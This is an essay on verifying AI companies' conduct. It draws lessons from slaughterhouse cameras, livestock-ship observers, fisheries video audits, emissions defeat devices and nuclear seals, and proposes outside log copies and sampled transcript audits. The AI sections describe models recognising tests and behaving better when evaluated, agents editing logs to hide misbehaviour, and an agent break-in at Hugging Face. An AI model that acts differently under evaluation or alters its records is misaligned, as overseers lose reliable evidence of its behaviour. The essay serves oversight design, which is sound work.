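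Hidden filming can prove that something happened but not how common it is, because campaigners choose the farms and the clips and rarely say how many hours of ordinary work they left out. In November 2026 the dairy co-operative Arla stopped collecting milk from several farms after a year-long investigation by the Animal Justice Project, which alleged 360 breaches. FarmingUK's *Arla and Tesco suspend dairy farms after shocking welfare allegations* (2026) notes that no court or regulator has established the alleged breaches, and that another certification scheme, Red Tractor, questioned the use of edited footage and asked when and where the incidents took place. Arla's own inquiry did confirm unacceptable behaviour.

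Certifiers tend to go too far in the other direction. In February 2026 activists flew a drone over a certified calf ranch in California and filmed workers kicking and punching calves. The Los Angeles Times' *Footage shows Central Valley dairy workers kicking young calves* (2026) reports that the ranch's certifier and a milk brand that bought from the same owners held an audit and concluded that the abuse was isolated. They may be right, but an audit that everyone knows about, held just after a scandal, is weak evidence of how workers behave when they think nobody is watching.

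### Announced and unannounced visits

When a visit is announced, the right people are there, they have found the documents, and the inspector doesn't waste a day. Some of the preparation also has lasting benefits, since a slaughterhouse that repairs its stunning gun the week before an audit has a working gun afterwards. But an announced visit can miss conduct that workers can easily stop for a morning, such as hitting animals.

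Whether surprise visits find more than announced ones depends on what the inspector is looking for. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017) reports a nationwide randomised trial in Denmark, which found that unannounced visits were no better at detecting quality problems. A likely explanation is that much of what hospital surveyors check, such as written procedures and established routines, is hard to change in the few weeks between the notice and the visit. The trial is a good reason not to expect surprise to fix every weakness in an inspection, but it is much weaker evidence about conduct that people can stop in seconds.

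Even a surprise visit gives some warning, because someone has to let the inspector in. After Hallmark, the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service said in *Questions and Answers Hallmark/Westland Meat Packing Co* (2008) that inspectors should, when possible, check handling from out of the workers' plain view, because workers might notice them. The veterinarian at Hallmark said he had asked to make unannounced visits after hours, when many plants unload cattle, but his supervisors refused because of possible liability. The visits might not have caught the filmed abuse, which happened mainly in working hours. But the undercover investigator could film only during those hours, so nobody knows how the night shift handled cattle.

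A single visit is also a very small sample. In another British case, activists filmed a pig farm for six weeks, and the footage appeared to show one injured pig getting visibly worse over that time, according to The Independent's *‘Outdoor-bred’ RSPCA Assured pigs found ‘suffering and lame’ in farm barns*. The certifier replied in RSPCA Assured's *Pig farm investigation* (2026) that the injured pigs were in a hospital pen and already receiving treatment when the activists filmed them, though it still gave the farm a formal warning and sanctions. Both accounts of the pigs could be accurate. An inspector visiting for one day could have confirmed the treatment, but not whether an animal had been declining for six weeks.

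Surprise visits are more useful when the inspector also picks the sites at random. In 2024, after campaigners had filmed around 40 farms, the RSPCA sent inspectors to more than 200 randomly chosen members of a scheme with almost 4,000, according to BBC's *RSPCA launches review of farm animal welfare scheme* (2024). Random selection lets inspectors estimate how common problems are across all the farms, which they can't do from the campaigners' footage or from visits prompted by complaints. If 200 random visits found no problems, inspectors could be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of members, or some 60 farms, had a problem visible on the day.

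### How many observations it takes

The same arithmetic applies to any inspection. Suppose each observation has a probability p of containing a violation, regardless of what the other observations contain. The probability that n observations contain no violation is (1−p)^n, so the probability of finding at least one is 1−(1−p)^n.

If workers break a rule 1% of the time, an inspector who makes 100 observations will see at least one violation 63% of the time. In more than a third of such inspections, a site that breaks the rule regularly looks perfect. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the inspector needs 299 observations. The numbers get worse quickly as violations become rarer:

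| Share of observations with a violation | Chance that 100 observations find one | Observations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

This explains why Grandin's audit could work well while inspectors missed the abuse at Hallmark. In 1996 about one shot in ten failed, so checking 100 animals was enough to reveal the problem. A plant that stunned 90% of its cattle at the first attempt would reach the 95% pass mark about 6% of the time. But Hallmark slaughtered about 500 animals a day. If workers had beaten one of them each day, an auditor who watched a random 100 would have had a 20% chance of seeing it.

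The formula also assumes that workers behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. If they break the rule 1% of the time when alone but only 0.1% of the time when an inspector is present, 100 observations will find a violation only about 10% of the time. This change in conduct, called the observer effect, weakens the evidence from a clean inspection more than the fall from 63% to 10% might suggest.

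Suppose an inspector initially thinks it equally likely that a site never breaks a rule and that it breaks the rule 1% of the time. If workers ignore the inspector, 100 clean observations reduce the probability that the site is a rule-breaker from 50% to 27%. If the inspector's presence cuts violations to 0.1%, the same observations reduce it only to about 47%.

It can also be wrong to assume that violations are spread evenly or that inspectors recognise every violation they see. Violations often cluster. If all the abuse happens on the night shift under one supervisor, the information from 100 observations on a Tuesday morning is closer to that from one observation than from 100 independent ones. An inspector who notices only half of the violations needs about twice as many observations.

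An inspector has a better chance of finding violations by looking where they are most likely. In its review, the USDA OIG argued that plants like Hallmark's needed more attention because weak and sick cows are harder to move, which tempts workers to use force. If violations occur 10% of the time in the riskiest place, 29 observations there give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But those results cannot be used to estimate the rate across the site, so the inspector also needs some randomly chosen observations.

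### Conduct that follows the test

Air pollution data offer a direct measure of the observer effect. Under the Clean Air Act, many American monitoring sites measured particle pollution only once every six days. The Environmental Protection Agency published the dates in advance, so polluters could find out when these sites would not be measuring. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared pollution on scheduled and unscheduled days using satellite measurements, which continued when the ground monitors were off.

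The air was on average about 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days. This difference was small, but it was larger when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal standard, which is when an accurate reading matters most. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. This suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions, although warnings are a legitimate public health measure and the satellite data cannot show intent.

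Even if every monitor in Zou's study had worked perfectly, the readings could still have given a misleading picture of the year. Finding the problem required a second measurement on a different schedule. Randomizing the monitoring schedule would have been an inexpensive improvement, since nobody could have planned around the dates without knowing them.

Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test, so the company didn't need to know when one would take place. American regulators tested emissions in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The cars' software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect a test. It ran the emissions controls fully during tests but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

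Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson et al., 2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. When Californian and federal regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but emissions were still too high when the regulators tested again. In September 2015, while the regulators were refusing to approve its new models, the company admitted what the software did.

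More laboratory tests would not have helped, because each one would have triggered the same software. The formula for sample size does not help here because the rate of violations during the official test was zero. The road tests worked because the cars could not detect the measurement, and because the researchers measured the same outcome as the laboratory, which made the two results easy to compare.

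### What carries over to AI companies

An AI company will usually know when its auditor is coming, since it hires the auditor and arranges the access. Some of its preparation will be useful, but temporary changes are a concern. For example, a company that promised to have a person review every serious alert within four hours could assign three extra reviewers for the month of the audit, then return to its usual two-day backlog.

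An alert and its review normally leave two times in a log, so a verifier can check past conduct more easily than a farm inspector looking for workers who kick animals, which leaves no record. The verifier can request alerts from the months before the company knew there would be an audit, when staff had no reason to act differently. The company may still have altered or withheld some logs, but staff can't go back and review an old alert on time. The verifier should find out when the company first heard of the audit and sample randomly chosen days before that date, instead of accepting the company's examples.

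Someone has to watch conduct that leaves no record, such as how much attention a reviewer pays to an alert. Surprise visits are hard to arrange at a company that guards its model weights, because visitors need clearance and an account before they can see anything useful. Embedded evaluators are a better fit because they already have both, and can decide one morning to look at the previous night's alerts without telling anyone.

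But the inspectors at Hallmark were embedded too. They were there every working day and knew the workers, and they handed over some of their forms and dealt with abuse by talking to people informally. An embedded evaluator could easily do the same with friendly engineers who fix each problem as soon as someone points it out. The evaluator's instructions should require a written record of every breach, including those the company corrects on the spot, and managers outside the company should ask questions if the record stays empty. An empty record only suggests that breaches are going unrecorded, since eleven of the 49 large plants in Hallmark's group had no handling violations on file. But after the 2005 visit, it should have prompted someone to look. The problem continued after the scandal, and in a later review that covered concerns a senator raised in 2014, USDA OIG still had to recommend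 a process to make sure that inspectors completed their handling checks.

Rarity is a bigger problem for AI agents than for slaughterhouse workers, because a company may run a great many agents and a single bad run can do serious damage. If one run in 10,000 contains a serious violation, a verifier needs a random sample of nearly 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of including one. That is too many for people to read, but an AI classifier could screen them and pass the suspicious ones to a person. If the classifier misses half of the violations, the sample must be twice as large. Counting every action as a separate observation is also a mistake, because many actions can belong to one event, as the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face break-in did. A verifier who sampled thousands of actions from other weeks would have learned nothing about the break-in. It makes sense to choose some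 transcripts at random and the rest from risky areas, such as cyber evaluations and agents with access to outside systems.

Models, as well as staff, can change their behaviour when observed. A model can recognise a test and behave better during it, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being evaluated than when they did not.

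By early 2026, models' awareness of being tested had started to interfere with the testing. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and found no egregious misalignment. But the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The model would probably have behaved well in the tests whether or not it was aligned.

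Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the emissions test, so investigators could look for the code and the people who approved it. A model, by contrast, can learn in training to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone at the company intending it, and there is no line of code to find. A verifier who discovers this behaviour has therefore found a serious weakness in the company's evidence, but not necessarily any dishonesty.

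Researchers can alter a model's internal representations so that it is less likely to treat a situation as a test, then see whether its behaviour gets worse. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's behaviour got somewhat worse in some cases. The method is promising, but it requires access to the model's internals, and researchers can't be sure they have fully removed the model's tendency to treat the situation as a test.

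A verifier can get closest to seeing how a model behaves unobserved by sampling its real work. Transcripts of agents doing ordinary jobs for the company's engineers show what the model did when it had less reason to suspect a test. But the model may mistake a real job for a test, or a test for a real job, and real work rarely includes the extreme situations that evaluators most want to know about. A verifier could cover some of these situations by changing one detail of a real job, for example by leaving a password where the agent will find it. If the agent behaves well in formal tests but uses the password in the altered job, the verifier should give the formal tests very little weight.

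## Cameras and observers that the inspected business does not control

Inspectors and embedded evaluators eventually leave, so several industries have added something that keeps recording after they go, such as a camera over the slaughter line or on a fishing boat. On livestock ships, Australia uses a government observer who sails with the animals. These records are much more useful if the business being checked can't stop them, edit them or choose who sees them, but most of the schemes leave the business with at least one of those powers.

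| Scheme | Who owns the recorder | Who can stop it | Who stores the record | Who reviews it, and how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughterhouses, England | The slaughterhouse | The slaughterhouse, though this is an offence while live animals are present | The slaughterhouse, for 90 days | Official inspectors, at least 15 minutes per working day |
| Slaughterhouses, Spain | The slaughterhouse | The slaughterhouse, unlawfully | The slaughterhouse, for a month | Its own trained staff, on a schedule it writes, and officials from time to time |
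| Livestock ships, Australia | The government, which employs the observer | The exporter, by declaring that the ship has no spare cabin | The government | Government staff, all of the observer's data |
| Hook-and-line boats, British Columbia | A monitoring contractor supplies it | The crew, though other sensors reveal the gap | The contractor | The contractor, a random tenth of fishing events, or everything if the logbook is wrong |
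| Fishing boats, Australia | The boat's operator installs it | The crew, though it must work 95% of the time | The regulator collects it | At least 10% of each boat's shots (a shot is one setting and hauling of the gear) |

### Slaughterhouse cameras in England and Spain

Until 2018 English slaughterhouses could choose whether to install cameras. *The Mandatory Use of Closed Circuit Television in Slaughterhouses (England) Regulations 2018* (2023), Defra's review of the law that ended that choice, reports that by 2016 about half of the red-meat plants and 70% of the poultry plants in England and Wales had cameras, largely because retailers and certification schemes insisted. But only 37% of the plants with cameras had one on the stunning area, and almost a fifth said they would not give official veterinarians unrestricted access to the footage. The veterinarians could seize footage only if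 they already had reasonable grounds to believe there had been a breach, which were hard to establish without seeing the footage. Campaigners' hidden cameras caught deliberate cruelty even at plants that had their own cameras.

The UK Government's *The Mandatory Use of Closed Circuit Television in Slaughterhouses (England) Regulations 2018* (2018) ended this. Operators must have cameras that give a complete and clear picture of every area where live animals are present, and must keep the system working whenever animals are there. They must store the footage for 90 days. Inspectors can watch, copy or seize it, and an operator who fails to produce it without delay commits an offence. By early 2019 every slaughterhouse had complied.

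Inspection staff must watch at least 15 minutes of live or stored footage each working day and write down what they watched. In a plant with five cameras and an eight-hour shift, 15 minutes is about 0.6% of what the cameras record. Compassion in World Farming's *Review of The Mandatory Use of Closed Circuit Television in Slaughterhouses*, a campaign group's response to the review, points out that the benefits depend on how much of the footage anyone views.

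The footage has still been useful as evidence. Between 2019 and 2022 inspectors used stored recordings to support enforcement 117 times, and at least one case ended in a successful prosecution. In 2020/21 officials suspended or revoked 39 slaughter workers' certificates of competence, and used footage in 13 of those decisions. Inspectors detected at least a tenth of the breaches they found that year by watching live or recorded video.

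The evidence that cameras deter abuse is weaker. Serious welfare breaches fell by 30% in 2020/21, or by 11% if we exclude 98 breaches from the previous year that were connected with the introduction of the new rules. An 11% change over one year, during a pandemic, could have many causes, although Defra calls the reduction clear.

The Food Standards Agency, which inspects the plants, also told Defra of "numerous" losses of footage that its staff had requested for possible enforcement, but nobody published a count. An inspector who asks for a recording of an incident from the week before might be told that the hard drive has failed. The failure may be real, since cameras in slaughterhouses last about five years, half as long as the government had assumed, and those inside gas stunning systems sometimes need replacing every year. But the inspector can't distinguish an honest fault from a deletion,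 and the operator would know from the request which hour of footage mattered.

If the cameras sent their footage to someone outside the plant as they recorded it, the operator could still break a camera, but would have to do so before knowing which hour an inspector would ask about. This is the main reason to store footage outside the plant, and it applies even if nearly all operators are honest.

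The 90-day limit on storage also causes evidence to be lost. Prosecutors have up to three years to charge an operator with breaking the camera rules, but if a worker reports a beating in the fourth month after it happened, the plant may have lawfully erased the footage. Some respondents to the review wanted six months and others wanted 30 or 60 days. Defra kept 90, arguing that longer storage could add significant costs for little benefit to animals. The review put the policy's ten-year cost at £9.7 million, against an original estimate of £2.6 million, and attributed the increase mostly to replacement cameras and enforcement rather than storage.

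Spain followed in 2022, and MAPA's *España será el primer país de la UE con sistemas de videovigilancia* (2022), an agriculture ministry announcement, describes it as the first EU country to make such cameras compulsory. BOE's *Real Decreto 695/2022* (2022), the decree published in the official gazette, is stricter than England's law about what the cameras must capture. It prohibits blind spots and requires the cameras to record animals being unloaded outside normal hours, which the veterinarian at Hallmark had wanted to see. An operator that can't repair a broken camera must replace it within ten days of the breakdown.

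The Spanish decree is weaker on custody. The operator holds the passwords and appoints staff to watch a selection of footage that it chooses under its own written procedure. The staff log the date and camera of each viewing and whether they saw a breach. Officials can watch live or review stored footage, but the operator keeps the footage for only 30 days and the log for at least a year. After 30 days, an official can read that an employee watched camera 4 on 3 March and found nothing wrong, but can no longer check this against the footage, so the log entry is only an attestation.

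### Observers on livestock ships

On 1 August 2017 the *Awassi Express* left Fremantle in Western Australia with 63,804 sheep for Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. About 2,400 of them (3.76%) died of heat stress during the 23-day voyage, well above the 2% that counted as reportable. In April 2018 Australian television broadcast footage that a crew member had taken on this and four other voyages of the same ship. It showed thousands of sheep suffering from the heat, many caked in melted faeces.

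Officials could count the dead without the film, but the count couldn't show what conditions the other sheep had lived in for three weeks. On a long voyage, the person best placed to describe those conditions is normally a veterinarian hired by the exporter, who looks after the animals on the exporter's behalf and also sends daily and final reports to the regulator. The vet can, without lying, give the right number of deaths and treatments but mention the state of the pens in only half a line, and the exporter has no reason to ask for more. A later government review found that reports from vets and stock handlers often lacked the detail officials needed to make regulatory decisions.

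In May 2018 Australia's agriculture minister announced that an independent observer would sail on every ship carrying sheep or cattle and send back video and reports daily. He wanted "truth and proof from those boats". The observers, who are usually government employees, choose what to look at, take their own photographs and video, and enter them in the department's application. They now hand over the data when they return to Australia, so the regulator's daily reports still come from the vet or stock handler engaged by the exporter, or from the ship's master.

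According to the Inspector-General of Animal Welfare and Live Animal Exports' *Independent Observer Program* (2024), an official review, the observers found problems that nobody had reported before. Some ships had so little reserve fodder that crews needed to ration it, and observers raised concerns about the condition of the manure layer that builds up under the animals. Both problems would have been obvious to the people already on board. Some of the observers' findings led to changes in the national standards and in exporters' own approved procedures.

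The observers had no visible effect on deaths. The department compared 302 cattle voyages between July 2018 and June 2019, of which 100 had an observer. The death rate was 0.094% with an observer and 0.099% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't count heavily against the observers, because deaths were the one thing ships already reported. The *Independent Observer Program Review* (2024), a submission by the campaign group Vets Against Live Export, cites a voyage on which animals suffered heat stress for 21 consecutive days although only 0.08% died. The comparison is also mild evidence that the ships' masters, whose reports supplied the figures, weren't hiding deaths when no observer was aboard. If they had been, the reported death rate should have been lower on those voyages, and it wasn't. However, the department didn't assign observers at random, so the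 two groups of voyages may have differed in other ways.

The scheme's worst weakness is that the exporter can keep the observer off the ship. In 2023, 117 of 218 livestock voyages met the department's criteria for an observer, but only 12 of those carried one. For 68 of the others, the reason given was a lack of cabin space, which the department accepts on the basis of a sworn declaration and supporting evidence from the exporter. Some of the declarations were surely true, because cabins are scarce on small ships, but the department considers only three of the vessels without an observer too small to take one, and eleven had carried observers before the pandemic. Two ships had room for an observer when one exporter chartered them but not when others did. Some masters asked why they weren't getting an observer, which suggests that nobody had asked them about cabin space.

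As a result, the observers' 12 voyages covered only five of the 15 exporters, and one of the five accounted for half of the voyages. It is hard to learn much about an industry by observing only the companies that had room for an observer. The Inspector-General of Animal Welfare and Live Animal Exports recommended at least one observed voyage per exporter per year, whatever the exporter's risk. The department, which had by then been working on a new policy for almost four years, agreed.

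Coverage had been much better at the start. Observers sailed on 188 voyages before October 2019, when the department decided to concentrate on riskier routes. The share of voyages with an observer then fell from about half to about a quarter. In March 2020 the department suspended the programme because of the pandemic. It expected the suspension to last at least three weeks, but the programme didn't restart until May 2022. Sheep were the reason for the programme, yet RSPCA Australia's *Independent observer report analysis* counts observers on 53 of a reported 172 voyages with live sheep between April 2018 and May 2023.

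The department has also tried two ways of checking voyages without an observer. From November 2018 it told exporters to send photographs from a rotating selection of decks, some video and a daily checklist from each unobserved voyage. After reviewing more than 50 voyages, it concluded that this added nothing significant and largely dropped the requirement, though it revived extra reporting during the pandemic. It now has a better method, the directed spot-check, in which an official emails the ship's captain, names particular pens, and sets a deadline for the vet or stock handler to send pictures of them. Someone working for the exporter still takes the pictures, but the regulator chooses which pens they show. The department and the industry agree on little else about the programme, but both think that spot-checks improve assurance.

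Observers can also mislead by choosing which pictures to show. According to The Maritime Executive's *Live Export*, one government observer said, "I could make even the best of journeys look bad with selective imagery". Verifiers should therefore record how they chose their evidence, as companies should.

### Checking a skipper's logbook against video

Fisheries regulators have the most useful answer to the problem of volume because they stopped trying to watch everything. Skippers must record what they catch and throw back, but each boat has a quota, which gives them a motive to underreport. In April 2006 British Columbia put its commercial hook-and-line and trap boats for groundfish (species that live near the seabed) under full monitoring. *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates* (Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk, 2009) describes the equipment. Cameras film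 the side of the boat where the crew haul in the fish, and winch sensors linked to GPS record when and where they haul. Someone counts and weighs the whole catch at the dock. Crews must also bring ashore every rockfish they catch, so the dock count should match the logbook.

The skipper's logbook remains the main record, and the video is used to check it. Richard Stanley, a government fisheries scientist, and colleagues described this method in a 2011 paper on the advantages of an audit over a full review of the video. After a trip, a reviewer watches a random 10% of the fishing events and compares the fish in the video with those in the logbook. The logbook is accepted if the two agree closely enough. Otherwise, the reviewer watches all the video and the skipper pays for it. Slides from the monitoring contractor, Archipelago Marine Research (2011), show the logbook also being checked against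 the dockside count and the sensors. A skipper with an acceptable score goes fishing again, while one with a bad score faces consequences.

The reviewer's sample has a 90% chance of missing a single falsified event. But the skipper has to fill in the logbook before knowing which events the reviewer will pick, and getting caught once hurts the skipper far more than one false entry helps. A skipper who cheats routinely will soon get caught. Because the logbook itself is at risk, skippers have a reason to record every event accurately, including the 90% that nobody will compare with the video.

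A crew can cover a lens or pull out a cable, but if the sensors recorded the winch turning at the time, the reviewer can see that there should have been video.

The audit is also cheap. Archipelago Marine Research put its cost at about 200 Canadian dollars per day at sea, or 3% of the value of the catch. Reviewing all of the video would cost about 150% more, and human observers about 300% more. Environmental Defense Fund's *Fisheries Monitoring Roadmap* describes the fleet as about 202 boats with 11,545 days at sea. At that size, the audit would cost about 2.3 million dollars a year, full review 5.8 million and observers 9.2 million. The contractor sells camera monitoring, so its figure for observers may be too high, but the gap is large enough that the audit would still be cheaper if the figure were somewhat exaggerated.

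Australia's federal fisheries adopted a similar approach in 2015. According to EM4Fish's *Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring*, every boat above a minimum level of activity in these fisheries must carry cameras, and the regulator reviews a random selection of at least 10% of each boat's shots (deployments of fishing gear), with at least one a month. It reviews more footage where the risks are greater. In areas that matter to Australian sea lions, one fishery requires all footage to be analysed for encounters with protected species.

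In a 2019 paper, Timothy Emery and colleagues compared fishing logbooks from the first two years with cameras against those from earlier years. After the cameras arrived, skippers reported throwing back more fish and encountering more protected animals, though the size of the change varied between fisheries and species. The most likely explanation is that skippers had previously left things out, though some of the increase could be real, since the number of seabirds near the boats may also have changed. Anyone who trusted the old logbooks would have concluded that fishing practices got worse when the cameras were introduced.

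Cameras on only part of a fleet can also mislead, because skippers with a camera may fish differently from those without. The Nature Conservancy's *Accurately estimating catch* (2025) recommends independent monitoring of the whole fleet, with a random review of at least 20% of fishing activity. Recording every boat and sampling the footage afterwards is much better than recording only some boats, since nobody can tell in advance which hours will matter. The livestock observer scheme did the opposite. Officials assessed everything the observers brought back, but the observers did not sail on a random sample of ships.

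### Pollution monitors that report for themselves

Reported air pollution in China rose when local officials could no longer edit the data. These officials used to collect the readings and report them to their superiors, who judged them partly on the results. From 2013, the central government introduced automatic monitors that sent readings directly to it in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compared reported levels just before and just after the switch, using the different dates on which cities automated. Reported concentrations of PM10, a common measure of particles in the air, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no matching jump, so the air itself had not suddenly become dirtier.

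In Zou's American study, polluters who knew the monitoring schedule made the air about 1.6% cleaner on monitored days. In China, the reported numbers changed by 35%, about twenty times as much, without any change in the air, though some of that may come from better instruments rather than an end to falsification. The two studies measure different things in different countries, but the comparison suggests that a verifier should worry at least as much about who handles the data as about who knows when the measurement will happen. The change in China also mattered to the public, who searched online for face masks and air filters more often once the readings were automatic.

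Automatic reporting doesn't prevent tampering with the sensor. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton into the air intakes of automatic monitors, so the monitors transmitted readings of filtered air. A court jailed several of the officials in 2017.

### A live copy of AI logs

An AI company could do something similar by copying certain log entries, as its systems write them, to an outside organization such as an audit firm, a non-profit or a government institute. That organization would not delete anything on the company's instructions, and the verifier would work from its copy. A cheaper option is to send only a short digital fingerprint of each file, which can reveal a later edit but can't restore deleted content.

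No frontier AI company has publicly said that it keeps records with an outside party it does not control. Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators read records, but the records stay in the companies' own systems. Companies presumably store many logs with cloud providers, but a company still controls those logs if the provider will delete them at its request.

A live copy would solve the English inspector's problem, since the company could no longer lose a record after learning that someone wanted it. It would also help against agents that cover up their own misbehaviour. If an entry is copied outside the company's systems within a second of being written, and an agent edits the local log an hour later, the two versions will differ.

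Most of the claims that verifiers need to test require only short entries. For each agent run these could include:

- when the run started and ended
- which version of the model it used
- what permissions it had
- whether the monitor was connected
- when each serious alert arrived, and when a person reviewed it.

The holder could also receive a record of every change to the list of people who can read the model weights. For riskier work, such as cyber evaluations, the verifier would also want full transcripts.

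A frontier company could easily afford to store the transcripts. Suppose it runs a million agent tasks a day, and each transcript has 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 400 kilobytes of text. That comes to 400 gigabytes a day, or 146 terabytes a year. At roughly $20 per terabyte per month, an ordinary price for cloud storage, keeping a full year of transcripts would cost about $3,000 a month. Images and files could make that ten times higher, which would still be trivial for such a company. The short entries for a day would fit easily on a phone. As in the fisheries, the main expense is paying people to review the record, which the verifier can reduce by checking only a sample.

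The serious objection is the risk to companies' secrets. Transcripts contain source code, unpublished research, customers' data and sometimes unfixed security holes. A holder that served several companies would be a very attractive target for spies. Even the short entries show the number and timing of runs, which reveal roughly how much computing power a company has and what it is working on.

Encryption would remove much of the problem for transcripts. The company would encrypt each one before sending it and keep the key, so neither the holder nor a thief who broke in could read it. When a verifier picked a run, the company would decrypt only that transcript. If it refused or claimed to have lost the key, the verifier could report that the company had failed to provide the transcript of a specific run the verifier had chosen. The short entries would have to stay readable so that the verifier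 could choose runs from them, and the company would have to accept some leakage there. A delay before anyone but the holder sees the entries might reduce it.

The company would still write the software that decides what to log and what to send, and could use it to keep events out of the record. A verifier should read the settings, and should sometimes start an agent run without notice to check that the log entry reaches the holder. The holder should also raise an alarm when entries stop arriving. Australia's standard for boats, which requires cameras to work 95% of the time, would be far too loose for AI companies. It allows about 18 days a year without recording, and OpenAI's agents needed only two and a half days to break into Hugging Face. An AI company should have to explain every gap separately, and agents that can reach outside systems should stop when the copying stops.

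British Columbia's audit would fit well with this arrangement. The company already keeps a list of alerts and incidents, which could serve as the logbook. Each month it could give the list to the verifier, who would choose a tenth of the runs at random from the holder's copy and check whether the list describes them correctly. If the mismatch was bad, the company would pay for a full review. This would work for frequent conduct, such as reviewing alerts on time, but would do much less to catch very rare violations. Finding those would still take an AI classifier, and the company would have to let it read all the transcripts.

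Spot-checks on transcripts, like those on livestock ships, are much better evidence when someone outside the company already holds a copy of each transcript, or at least a cryptographic fingerprint of it. A verifier could do without the outside holder, which would be cheaper, by naming ten runs from the previous night and asking for the transcripts within an hour. But an AI company's machines can write a convincing transcript in a minute, whereas a ship's vet can't clean out a filthy pen in an hour.

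## Keeping records from being altered after they are made

Suppose an audit firm receives the log of a cyber evaluation in March and reports in June that the monitor was off for two days. The company replies that its copy has no gap. Someone has changed one of the two copies since March, and the firm needs a way to show that its copy is unchanged.

Police and courts had this problem long before computers. They deal with it through a chain of custody, a written account of everyone who held a piece of evidence from the moment someone collected it. For a computer log the procedure has six steps, and somebody writes a dated, signed entry at each one:

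1. Collect. The verifier copies the log from the system that wrote it, and notes the machine, the time and the exact search. A search for "serious alerts" leaves out everything the company labelled "moderate".
2. Identify. The copy gets a number and a digital fingerprint.
3. Seal. The verifier encrypts the copy or puts it on a disk that nobody can write to.
4. Transfer. The sender and the receiver both sign, and the receiver checks the fingerprint again.
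5. Store. A short list names the people who can reach the copy, and the system records each visit.
6. Open. Two people check the seal before anyone reads the contents, then work from a second copy.

If an entry is missing from the custody log, the verifier can no longer rule out that the evidence was changed. For example, if an engineer kept a disk in a bag over a weekend and nobody recorded it, the contents are probably unchanged, but a company that dislikes the finding will use the gap to dispute it.

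The procedure also protects the company from the verifier. Verifiers are small organisations that hold valuable material. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. If an intruder altered a verifier's files, a company that had kept a fingerprint of each file it handed over could show which ones had changed.

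### Seals and cameras in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors count and measure the material at a plant, then leave, often for months. Measuring everything again at each visit would take too long, so they seal the containers and leave cameras running. If the seals and recordings are intact when the inspectors return, they can still rely on the earlier measurements. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

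According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, the agency records the unique markings inside each metal seal before sending it to a plant. When the seal comes back, staff check that it is the original and that nobody has tampered with it. The agency uses about 20,000 of these single-use seals a year. It checks about 1,000 fibre-optic seals on site, using a camera to record each seal's unique signature at installation for comparison at later visits.

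A seal lets inspectors find out that someone has opened a container, but it can't stop anyone with a pair of cutters from getting through the wire. Inspectors must examine the container and the wire as well as the seal, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). Otherwise they could find the seal intact and miss a hole in the back of the container. Where material is hard to reach, the agency often uses two devices, such as a seal and a camera, chosen so that no single fault or trick would defeat both. It sets its cameras to take pictures at intervals much shorter than the minimum time someone would need to remove the material, so that at least two pictures show any movement.

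Custody matters more for AI companies than for most nuclear plants because nobody can go back and measure what an AI company did months earlier. If a seal breaks in a nuclear storeroom, inspectors can usually measure the material again. A closer comparison is spent fuel on its way to permanent burial. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) points out that inspectors can't check the fuel again after burial, so they have to track it without a break from its final measurement onwards.

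### When the plant owns the instruments

Nuclear plant operators already weigh and track much of what inspectors want to know, and a second set of instruments is expensive, so the IAEA sometimes shares equipment with the operator. This is the nuclear arrangement most like an AI audit, where the company's own software writes nearly every log.

The sharing comes with strict conditions. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, list them:

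- The equipment stays under seal, and the operator cannot touch it unless the IAEA is present.
- The IAEA approves and installs every upgrade and software patch.
- A cryptographic process authenticates the data before the operator could change them. It gives assurance about which sensor they came from, when it took them, and that nobody has altered them since.
- The operator sees the data, if at all, only after declaring its own figures.

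The last condition matters because every instrument has some error. If a batch weighs 100 kilograms but the instrument reads 99, an operator who has seen the reading can declare 99 and leave the other kilogram unrecorded.

Operators who face these restrictions tend to ask why the agency doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust operators want would often let them alter the equipment or the data, which would put the agency's independence in doubt, so the agency has to view its partner as a potential adversary. They assume this adversary has a government's resources, plenty of time at the site, and complete knowledge of the system except its passwords and secret keys. They write that an agency without adequate protections can only answer "I don't know" when asked whether anybody has ever tampered with its data.

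Protection can sometimes be added to an instrument that the operator keeps. Finch and colleagues describe a device that taps the signal from the operator's instrument, as close to the sensor as possible, and sends the inspectors an exact, authenticated copy without disturbing the plant. Engineers have tested it at Springfields, a nuclear fuel site in England.

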